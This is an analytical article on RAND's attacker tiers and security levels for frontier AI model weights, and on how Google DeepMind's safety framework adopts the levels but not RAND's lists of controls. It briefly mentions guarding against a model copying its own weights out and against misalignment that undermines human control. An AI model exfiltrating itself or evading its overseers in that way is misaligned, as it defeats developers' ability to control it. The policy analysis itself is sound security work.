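# Adopting RAND's attacker tiers without its benchmark security measures

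## What did RAND define, and what did it list?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together encode what it can do. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the outputs. This lets them refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

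A security level for model weights describes how well a developer protects them, and against whom. Several AI companies use levels from RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation. RAND sorted attackers into five tiers by resources and skill, and defined each of five security levels by the tier it should stop. For each level, it also listed controls, which are specific protective measures such as keeping the weights off employees' laptops. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, have since cited the levels but chosen their own controls.

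### Why stolen weights matter

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the levels, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of using a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

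An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model at once and train it further for other purposes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how, contrasts this with stealing a training technique, which is worth much less to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The developer also cannot take back stolen weights. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites press reports about a language model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral.

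RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice or block, and most people who use the model never need to read the file. RAND excluded models whose weights the developer publishes, because guarding one copy of a public file would not keep it secret.

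If a model could help someone carry out, say, a biological or cyber attack, its theft matters to people outside the company that owns it. That concern is behind frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, including security against theft. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. When Nevo and colleagues wrote the RAND report, these policies often named the attackers that a model should withstand, but none had a concrete plan of security measures. The report was meant to connect the attackers to specific measures, so that people outside a company could understand how much protection its measures actually provide.

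RAND's report first defines tiers of attacker and lists attack methods. It then scores how feasible each method is for each tier, and sets out security levels with a list of controls for each.

### Five tiers of attacker

RAND calls the tiers "operational capacity" categories, hence the abbreviation OC. Each one describes an operation of at most roughly a given size.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
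|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
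| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
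| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The tier titles are only illustrations, and the definition prevails if it conflicts with the title. Each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it.

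A tier describes an operation rather than an organisation. A capable hacking group belongs in OC2 when it attacks at random and in OC3 when it spends months on one target. Leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A claim to be "secure against nation-states" could therefore mean either tier, even though a single OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one.

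OC3 awkwardly combines insider threats (the risk that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief) with foreign criminal gangs, which have money and tools but start with no inside access. Nevo and colleagues grouped the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors and their scores

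An attack vector is one method of getting closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system (3)
- attacks specific to AI systems (5)
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
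- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

The researchers generally listed an attack vector only if they had evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. They made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a method was new but likely, or when several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Much of the evidence is mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

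The researchers then asked experts how feasible each vector is for each tier. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. They estimate the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace security. For vectors that involve beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. Success means real progress towards the weights, though other barriers may remain. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to bear the cost and risk, and each is for the most capable actor in the tier.

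An attack with a score of 1 can therefore still succeed. At the top of that score's range, a 20% chance per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Nevo and colleagues warn that the combined odds rise with the number of attempts.

The scores are based on interviews with 32 experts according to the methodology chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Of the 32, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which would have to carry out the recommendations. Eight of those 14 worked in security. The other interviewees were six government information-security specialists, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

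The researchers circulated draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most people who gave feedback commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if documented attacks contradicted it. They describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The scores are best read as structured judgement from 2024, firmer for the lower tiers, where the experts' views converged, than for OC4 and OC5.

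### Five levels, and a benchmark for each

RAND defines each security level, or SL, by the attacker tier of the same number.

- **SL1:** a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
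- **SL4:** a system that can likely thwart most of the routine operations that leading state-level attackers run (OC4).
- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the majority of the operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority (OC5).

Each of these definitions is a security goal that names the attacker to stop but not the controls for doing so. The wording also gets weaker at the top, changing from a system that "can likely" stop the attacker to one that could plausibly be claimed to.

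RAND lists the controls for each level separately and calls each list a benchmark. A benchmark here is an estimate of the minimum set of measures a system needs to meet the level's goal, not a test of a model's performance. RAND offers the benchmarks for information and not as a standard. A system with every control on the SL3 list is therefore not at SL3 if a criminal group could still readily steal the weights, while a system with an unusual set of controls qualifies if they do stop such groups.

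The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders because they belong to OC3, but RAND says they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's 2024 attacker tiers and security levels and apply the same method to research know-how, listing 44 attack vectors instead of 38. They rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and call the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2, so "SL4" alone no longer shows which asset the company means.

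### From a score to a list of controls

A control that counters a given attack vector goes into the benchmark of the lowest security level (SL) whose attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector.

RAND scores bribery 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. The score first rises above 1 at OC3, so measures against bribery start at SL3, where RAND first lists an insider threat programme. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as electromagnetic emissions, score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Measures against them therefore start at SL4, where RAND lists shielding against the simplest emission attacks. Old software flaws that a victim has failed to patch already score 3 for amateurs (OC1), so RAND lists regular updates at SL1.

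Applying the rule to the whole score table adds ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. By this count, the threat widens most at SL3, when insiders and organised crime are added. The table gives nine vectors that only OC4 or OC5 could manage, whereas RAND counts eight in its text and, in its summary, about a dozen that only states could manage.

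The rule is also limited because it depends only on the level at which an attack first becomes feasible. The score for evading physical access controls rises from 3 at OC4 to 5 at OC5, and the score for an armed break-in rises from 2 to 4, but neither change adds anything to the SL5 list. Only one vector is new at that level, yet the SL5 benchmark adds around twenty measures, so most of them must have come from somewhere other than the rule.

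The benchmark lists came from expert judgement. RAND says that scores for single vectors cannot capture how measures interact, the need for several lines of defence in case one fails, or factors unconnected with any particular vector. The researchers repeatedly took draft lists back to the experts and looked for compromises where the advice conflicted, and they say they followed no strict formula. Because SL3 faces a mixed tier of attackers, they included every measure needed against either insiders or outside groups. The experts agreed far more about the lists for the lower levels than about those for SL4 and SL5.

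### How the lists harden

From SL2 upwards, each benchmark begins by requiring everything in the levels below to be implemented. The table tracks six themes across the lists.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security layers | No number given | No number given | Two | Four | Eight |
| Zero-trust maturity stage | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal | Optimal, carried over |
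| Outside standards | No further standard | NIST Secure Software Development Framework | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; later CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |
| Storage of the weights | Internal, with best-effort encryption | On servers only, with managed encryption keys | Centralised, on dedicated devices | Isolated, with hardware limits on output rate | On a completely isolated network |
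| Staff | Basic security training on joining | Regular mandatory training and drills | Insider threat programme | Advanced programme; occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| Testing | Internal reviews | Mandatory external reviews; rewards for reported flaws | Elite external team simulating attackers | Manual and automated attempts to extract the weights | Active search for undiscovered flaws |

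The change in the assumed attacker is clearest in the number of layers. RAND explains the increase in terms of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. An attacker with two zero-days may get through one barrier and be stopped or noticed at the next, while an attacker with fifty can defeat the monitoring as well as the barriers. RAND scores direct access to zero-days at scale as 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so more layers make sense as the tiers rise. But those scores don't determine the specific sequence of two, four and eight layers. That sequence is a judgement, and a developer with three good layers could reasonably ask which level it has reached.

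Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that no user or device gets access just by being inside the company's network. The four stages come from a maturity model by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency. RAND assigned one stage to each of the first four levels, and SL5 has the same stage as SL4 because the model has no fifth.

Most of the outside standards come from the US government. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote SP 800-171 for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and CMMC is the Defense Department's certification scheme for its suppliers. FedRAMP High is the strictest baseline for cloud services that federal agencies buy, while SLSA is a set of requirements for the integrity of software supply chains. "Top Secret/SCI" refers to the handling of the most sensitive classified intelligence.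 A single line in RAND's list can therefore add many requirements from another document, and someone has to decide what qualifies under the words "or equivalent".

At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. This limit makes sense only because the weights file is so large. To use illustrative figures that are not RAND's, a terabyte leaving at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days, and the defenders may notice in that time. RAND also calls for confidential computing at SL4, in which the processor keeps data protected from the rest of the machine even while working on it. RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

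SL1 and SL2 consist largely of good industry practice, applied without gaps. SL3 focuses on reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. By SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and the list also covers company governance, including vetting investors and having a security team that does not have to defer to other departments.

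RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Several measures on the list still had to be developed, although RAND avoided any that depended on novel research. It gave five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take. Ordinary commercial use is the hardest problem, because a product has to answer requests from the internet, while weights that nobody is serving to customers can be kept on an isolated network. For this use, RAND recommended developing a device, modelled on the tamper-resistant modules that hold cryptographic keys, that would run the model and return its answers without releasing the weights.

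## How did Google DeepMind adopt RAND's levels without RAND's controls?

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The framework centres on critical capability levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. One of those safeguards is security for the model's weights, which Google has described partly in RAND's terms in every version.

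At first Google wrote its own security levels, listed measures for each and gave rough RAND equivalents. In February 2025 it switched to RAND's levels, deleted its own measures and said its references to those levels did not include RAND's lists of controls. It has since put some measures back, as examples of what a level may involve.

### Version 1.0: Google's own levels

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, had five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Google estimated the nearest RAND level for all but the lowest.

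| Google's level | Measures | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control and secure software development | None given |
| 1, controlled access | Limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models; locked-down storage; development models isolated from production models; SLSA Build L3 for tracing a model's origin | L3 |
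| 2, lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, unless there is a business need | L3–L4 |
| 3, high-trust developer environments | Access only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | L4 |
| 4, advanced protection | Weights generally out of human reach; Google's own AI chips with confidential computing; dedicated hardware for high-value models; as little trusted code as possible | L5 |

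Text copied from the PDF gives the equivalent of Google's level 1 as "RAND L3.5", but the 5 is almost certainly a footnote mark, which makes the equivalent L3. Google's other RAND equivalents all end in a full stop, the document has no other mark for footnote 5, and that footnote, at the bottom of the same page, links to a RAND paper.

The link leads to an interim RAND report from 2023, which Nevo and colleagues name as the forerunner of their final report. The final report came out only days after Google's framework, so Google's RAND equivalents refer to the interim version and fit the final lists poorly. RAND's final benchmarks introduce SLSA Level 3 at SL4, while Google put its SLSA requirement lower, at the level it equated with L3. RAND lists confidential computing from SL4, but Google placed it higher, at the level it equated with L5.

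Even in version 1.0, Google described the measures only as mitigations that "may be applied" to model weights. It did not assign a security level to any CCL, leaving that for future work. If a model approached a CCL before the right protection was ready, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. But because no CCL had an assigned security level, a reader could not tell what security Google would consider appropriate.

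### Version 2.0: RAND's levels and no list

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, supplied the missing mapping. For models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, it recommended "security controls and detections at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". It recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

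In the same revision, Google replaced its own five levels and every measure attached to them with a short passage. In it, Google explains that when it refers to a RAND level, it means "the security principles in their framework, rather than the benchmarks". Google also quotes, in a footnote, RAND's caution against treating the benchmarks as a standard.

Google's further reason was that it expects the concrete measures needed for each level to "evolve substantially", because AI security is an area of active research. This is a fair argument against fixing a list permanently, but a weaker one against publishing a list at all, since Google could have issued a dated list and revised it along with the rest of the framework.

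The change left outsiders with less to examine, because version 2.0 specified only which attackers Google's security should stop. Under version 1.0, they could at least ask Google whether it isolated development models from production models.

The RAND numbers also look lower in version 2.0. Google recommended SL2 for most CCLs, whereas its first step above ordinary industry practice in version 1.0 was already roughly RAND L3. That alone does not show that Google lowered its standard, because Google did not specify in version 1.0 which level each capability needed, and the two sets of RAND numbers come from different reports.

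Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, lists the new security recommendations first among the changes. It attributes them to "wider research" without naming RAND, and does not mention that the measures had been removed. It also urges developers to speed up work on common industry standards.

### How the wording changed in 3.0 and 3.1

Google published version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 still appears to be in force. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found in late September that it was the latest edition Google listed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, covers tracked capability levels, a lower tier of thresholds introduced in version 3.1.

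| | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google takes from RAND | "security principles" | "security goals and principles" | "security goals and principles" |
| RAND's benchmarks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Label for the level in the CCL tables | RAND SL 2, 3 or 4 | Security level 2, 3 or 4 | Security level 2+, 3 or 4 |
| Example measures | None | For levels 2, 3 and 4 | For levels 2+, 3 and 4 |
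| What the security should prevent | Theft of weights | Theft, including by the model itself | Theft, including by the model itself, and unauthorised changes to weights |

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) drops RAND's name from the levels in its tables. A footnote defines "security level N" as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N", but excludes RAND's benchmark security measures. Version 3.1 repeats the footnote word for word.

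Adding "goals" to "principles" made the borrowing clearer. "Principles" could mean almost any general security advice, whereas the goal of each RAND level names an attacker tier. Even so, in both later versions of the framework, Google mentions only one tier, OC3, and only when explaining its recommendation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Version 3.0 also brought measures back, in footnotes that say what each level "may include":

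- **Level 2:** control over access to models, physical security, authentication, protection of employees' devices, secure storage of models, vulnerability management, and detection of and response to suspicious activity.
- **Level 3:** mitigations aligned with SL2, plus measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data leaving.
- **Level 4:** mitigations aligned with SL2 and SL3, plus measures to isolate the weights, improve data-centre security, harden infrastructure further and leave attackers fewer ways in.

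Parts of the 2024 ladder are recognisable here, such as the rule against unilateral access, but the new entries are much less specific. "Physical security controls" could mean a locked server room or a guarded building with searches at the door. The word "may" also allows Google to use different measures or omit any of these.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the examples for levels 3 and 4 but based both on Security Level 2+, a new level that Google created, instead of SL2. It removed the list for plain level 2. Google also said its actual controls come from its common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, a company-wide approach with six broad elements, such as "automated defenses" and "end-to-end risk assessments". Google does not say which of these controls belong to which level.

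Another new passage in version 3.1 lets Google wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific mitigations, based on the threats at that time. This works for measures that a company can add quickly, such as extra monitoring, but works poorly for dedicated hardware or an isolated data centre, which take a long time to build. A company that expects to need level 4 therefore has to decide on much of that level's security in advance.

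Google also changed its approach to pausing. In version 1.0, it said it would pause or take other steps if protection fell behind. In version 2.0, it said only that its response might involve a pause. Since version 3.0, it has instead set conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable for further development or deployment. These conditions imply that Google would hold back a model that failed them, but Google no longer says so directly.

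### Which capability gets which level

Google's recommendations have changed little since version 2.0, apart from the move to 2+. In the table, a dash means the version has no such CCL.

| CCL | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift: helps actors with limited resources towards a mass-casualty attack | SL2 | 2 | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
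| Cyber autonomy: makes attacks on weakly defended organisations far cheaper | SL2 | – | – | Thieves could attack at scale, but defences may improve too, and stronger security costs innovation |
| Cyber uplift: helps with high-impact attacks | SL2 | 2 | 2+ | From 3.0: states might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make the cost of higher levels hard to justify |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | – | 2 | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself, so costly security is hard to justify |
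| AI research acceleration: speeds up AI progress substantially | SL3 | 3 | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models; from 3.0, Google adds that weights matter less without the systems around them |
| AI research automation: fully automates the work of AI researchers | SL4 | 4 | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial costs, but the whole field must adopt the level |

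Google changed the titles and definitions of the CCLs between versions. In version 2.0, for example, research acceleration meant progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. In version 3.0, Google dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates". The recommended level stayed at 3, but it became harder to identify when it applies.

Some thresholds have no numbered security level. In version 2.0, Google dropped a separate CCL for autonomous models, though it noted that SL2 would be adequate against their misuse. It has not recommended a level for its thresholds on misalignment, the risk that a model itself undermines human control. It also did not recommend one for the tracked capability level it added for CBRN risks in version 3.1.

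Google justifies the lower levels partly by arguing that higher ones would hinder innovation. In version 3.1, it gives this reason for every CCL except CBRN uplift. The argument is plausible, since a researcher who needs a colleague's approval to open the weights will work more slowly. But Google does not estimate the size of the effect or say which controls would cause it, so a reader cannot tell whether the same protection might be possible while hindering innovation less.

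The cyber recommendation shows how this reasoning differs from RAND's definitions. Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. On RAND's scale, a developer needs SL4 to stop even routine state operations. Google recommends a lower level because it expects defenders and society to adapt after a theft. That is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, and RAND's levels don't determine whether it is right.

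For CBRN risks, Google instead reasons that the people the model would help most have few resources, so they are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as OC3 groups would. The weakness in this reasoning is that these people don't have to steal the weights themselves. A capable criminal group could steal them and sell or publish them, giving the model to people who could never have broken into Google. Google itself says that a leak could be "highly damaging".

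Google's other main reason is that security works only if the whole field adopts it. If two companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights poorly, a thief can steal from that company, and the other's spending on security does little for public safety. Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem in its 2025 post.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind went further and said that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in version 3.0 but kept the argument behind it. For research automation, all three versions include the condition that the whole field must adopt level 4. The argument also requires that companies can tell whether their protection is similar, which is hard when they share a level number but not the controls.

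All the levels are formally recommendations to the field. Google describes each as the minimum that frontier developers should apply, and says its own security may commonly exceed it. Version 3.0 made the levels more binding on Google's own models by adding conditions for acceptable risk. The weights must reach the recommended security level, or Google must judge the protection adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches the security of comparable models. Version 3.0 gave these conditions only as examples of when risk would be acceptable, but version 3.1 made them firmer by deleting the words "for example".

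The security condition applies to further development as well as release. Google needs most of its safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model, but someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist.

### Security Level 2+

Security Level 2+ is Google's own addition, and RAND has no level of that name. Google DeepMind defines it as RAND's SL2 with further measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers from outside who do not work for a state. It recommends the level for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs. The additional measures "may include, for example":

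- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- review of training data for signs of tampering
- processing untrusted inputs only in sandboxes, which are environments cut off from other systems
- advanced tests in which a team imitates well-resourced attackers, including the skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for long periods
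- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

This list is more informative than the one Google gave for level 2 in version 3.0. A company either has a dedicated insider-risk team or it doesn't, whereas almost any company could claim to have "authentication measures". But the list covers only what Google might add to SL2. For SL2 itself, Google excludes RAND's benchmark and no longer offers its own list, so the baseline is only the goal of stopping most opportunistic professionals.

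The two groups of attackers that Google names are close to the ones RAND combined in OC3, the tier that defines SL3. Google still has a separate level 3 above 2+, with further measures against unilateral access and data theft. It does not explain which additional attackers level 3 should stop. Level 2+ may be meant to make theft harder for insiders and organised criminals, and level 3 to make them likely to fail.

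Google also raised the level without changing its stated reasons. The CBRN entry still argues that likely misusers pose less of a threat than OC3 groups. That argument supported stopping at level 2 in version 3.0, but in version 3.1 it accompanies a level aimed at much the same attackers as OC3. The cyber and manipulation entries keep their old reasons too. The change log gives the purpose of the increase, protection against non-state actors and insiders, but not why Google decided level 2 was no longer enough.

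It is also unclear how much Google changed in practice. Google says elsewhere in version 3.1 that its "baseline controls" already deal with insiders who might misuse a model, and gives background checks as an example. Background checks are also among the additional measures for 2+, so at least part of the new level may describe what Google was already doing.

Google gave its new Security Level 2+ little publicity. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, and Google later added a note on version 3.1 to the same post. The note covers the tracked capability levels and the fuller account of risk management, but not the new security level.

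A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, nonetheless saw 2+ as one of the two main changes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post that gives the researcher's own view and not GovAI's official position, concludes that the security standard "has been strengthened". The researcher considers the change especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insider threats as a serious risk for frontier AI companies.

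That reading is right about the goal, since Google now names insiders, whom RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out. It is less well supported on the controls. The author writes that version 3.1 "adds measures", but Google says only what those measures may include. In the same post, the author criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability, and finds the new governance section thin because Google does not say who makes which decisions or who can block a deployment. Those criticisms also apply to Security Level 2+, because Google's own staff decide which measures are enough to meet it.

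## Does RAND's report support separating the goal from the controls?

To justify leaving out RAND's lists of controls, Google DeepMind accurately quotes a sentence from chapter 6 of RAND's report. In it, RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and adds that they should inform security teams' decisions, not override them. The sentence supports the narrow claim that a RAND level differs from the list attached to it. It gives much less support to the idea that a company can set the list aside when judging whether it has reached the level, and RAND argues against that idea elsewhere in the chapter.

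### The disclaimer in context

Early in the chapter, RAND compares two kinds of security framework. In a flexible framework, each organisation works out its own requirements. RAND's example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and RAND observes that general frameworks of this kind have moved away from fixed levels in recent years. In a prescriptive framework, the author sets the requirements, which suits a narrow subject where the systems have a lot in common. RAND's examples are standards for industrial control systems and cryptographic modules, and SLSA, which it also uses in its SL4 list.

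An organisation can comply fully with a flexible framework and remain insecure because it had too little concrete guidance. Under a prescriptive framework, it may concentrate on the listed measures and neglect weaknesses specific to its own systems.

RAND places its benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end. It warns that organisations without a shared way of relating threats, measures and results can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. RAND considers these differences reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when a company is mainly protecting its own finances, but a problem when a failure would harm the public.

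RAND next discusses frontier safety frameworks, which still lacked concrete security plans, and offers its benchmarks as "a rough blueprint" for developing the frameworks further. The disclaimer comes directly afterwards and qualifies that suggestion. RAND intended the blueprint for policies like Google's framework, but Google quotes the disclaimer without the suggestion.

Google still has a legitimate reason for its footnote. A developer that promised "SL2" without explanation could appear to promise every item on the SL2 list, down to compliance with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. RAND did not ask for compliance with every item. Just after the disclaimer, RAND describes the benchmarks as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and expects the lists to need corrections over time. It also calls judging whether a real system meets a level "challenging and even controversial".

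In the same few paragraphs, though, RAND presents each list as its estimate of the minimum a system needs to meet the level's goals. A company that does less than that minimum should be able to explain why the estimate is wrong in its case.

### Where the experts agreed

How much weight the lists can bear depends partly on how far RAND's experts agreed about them, and that varied by level.

| RAND benchmark | Experts' views of the list | Where Google recommends the level |
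|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Significant convergence | SL2 is the baseline for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks |
| SL3 | Some wanted it slightly stricter, some slightly looser, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures | Models that accelerate AI research |
| SL4 and SL5 | Deep disagreement about what the levels would take | SL4 for models that automate AI research; SL5 for none |

Some experts in RAND's report thought the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, which would make much of the SL4 list a waste of money. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case no list could deliver SL5. This disagreement in RAND's own evidence gives a company good grounds for not treating the SL4 benchmark as binding.

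The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would significantly harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure without a drastic cut, for example to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this dispute with narrower interfaces that let researchers query a model without reading the whole weights file, so that more of them can work on the model without being able to copy its weights.

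The experts also disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters considered the limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate use, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that use. RAND still put hardware limits of this kind on the SL4 list, so a control's presence there doesn't mean the experts agreed on it.

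None of this gives Google much reason to exclude the SL2 list, because the experts largely agreed at that level. Google excludes the benchmarks at every level, even though its recommendations for all the misuse risks start from SL2.

The case is weaker for the SL2 measures specific to AI, such as adversarial training (training a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them) and adding a secret prefix to users' prompts. RAND found that the experts generally recognized that the effectiveness of many AI-specific measures was uncertain, and it expected its recommendations on them to change rapidly. A developer could plausibly drop both measures and still claim SL2, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping copies of the weights on employees' laptops.

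### The case for letting companies choose

RAND worries that lists distract, and its benchmarks give specific grounds for that worry. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which contributed most to security. RAND's commentary identifies some critical measures, but the lists are unranked. A company working through SL3 from top to bottom could give as much attention to keeping a risk register as to reducing the number of people with access to the weights, which RAND singles out as critical.

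Security controls also become outdated. In 2024, RAND left out two techniques, model pruning and network distillation, because it had little evidence that they worked, though it said they might turn out to be useful. A commitment tied to the 2024 text would hold companies to what experts knew at the time. Google makes this argument when it predicts that the concrete measures will change substantially.

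But controls age at different rates. Encryption, prompt software updates, hardware keys for logging in and records of who opened sensitive files were good practice before large language models existed. A new kind of attack is more likely to require additions to these measures than to make any of them obsolete. Ageing is therefore a better reason for flexibility about AI-specific defences and the higher levels than about most of SL2.

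A third argument is that large companies have unusual infrastructure. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so some of RAND's advice suits it poorly. At SL1, for instance, RAND advises organisations to rely on existing security products, because home-built ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than fix old ones. That is sound advice for a small developer but less relevant to a company that sells cloud services.

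RAND made some allowance for such differences, with qualifications like "if applicable" and "when available". Many of the items also specify a function but not how to implement it. A company with unusual infrastructure may need its own way to log every sensitive interaction with the weights, but it still needs the log. Unusual infrastructure therefore justifies using equivalent controls, but it does little to justify having no list of controls.

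Google could make a stronger argument that RAND's report covers fewer threats than Google wants to guard against. RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, and left protection against tampering to others. Google also wants its security to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights and to stop a model from copying itself out. In its section on AI research and misalignment, Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND did not design its framework specifically for that case. A company could implement RAND's entire SL3 list and still have gaps in these areas, so the list is incomplete for Google's purposes. That is a reason to add controls to the list, but it doesn't justify leaving any out.

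### The case against

Security teams can be badly wrong about what attackers can do. RAND found that even some senior experts did not know about certain attack tools or assumed they were infeasible, especially tools that states use. Cheap tools can surprise people too. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Money and skill don't guarantee safety either. RAND names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. The attack is too old to be good evidence about Google's defences today, but it shows that a rich and capable company can be breached by a fairly ordinary method.

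A list drawn from many experts gives some protection against one team's blind spots. In the report's introduction, RAND accepts that companies will develop their own threat models and cannot safely reveal everything about them. But it objects to a wholly internal process, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

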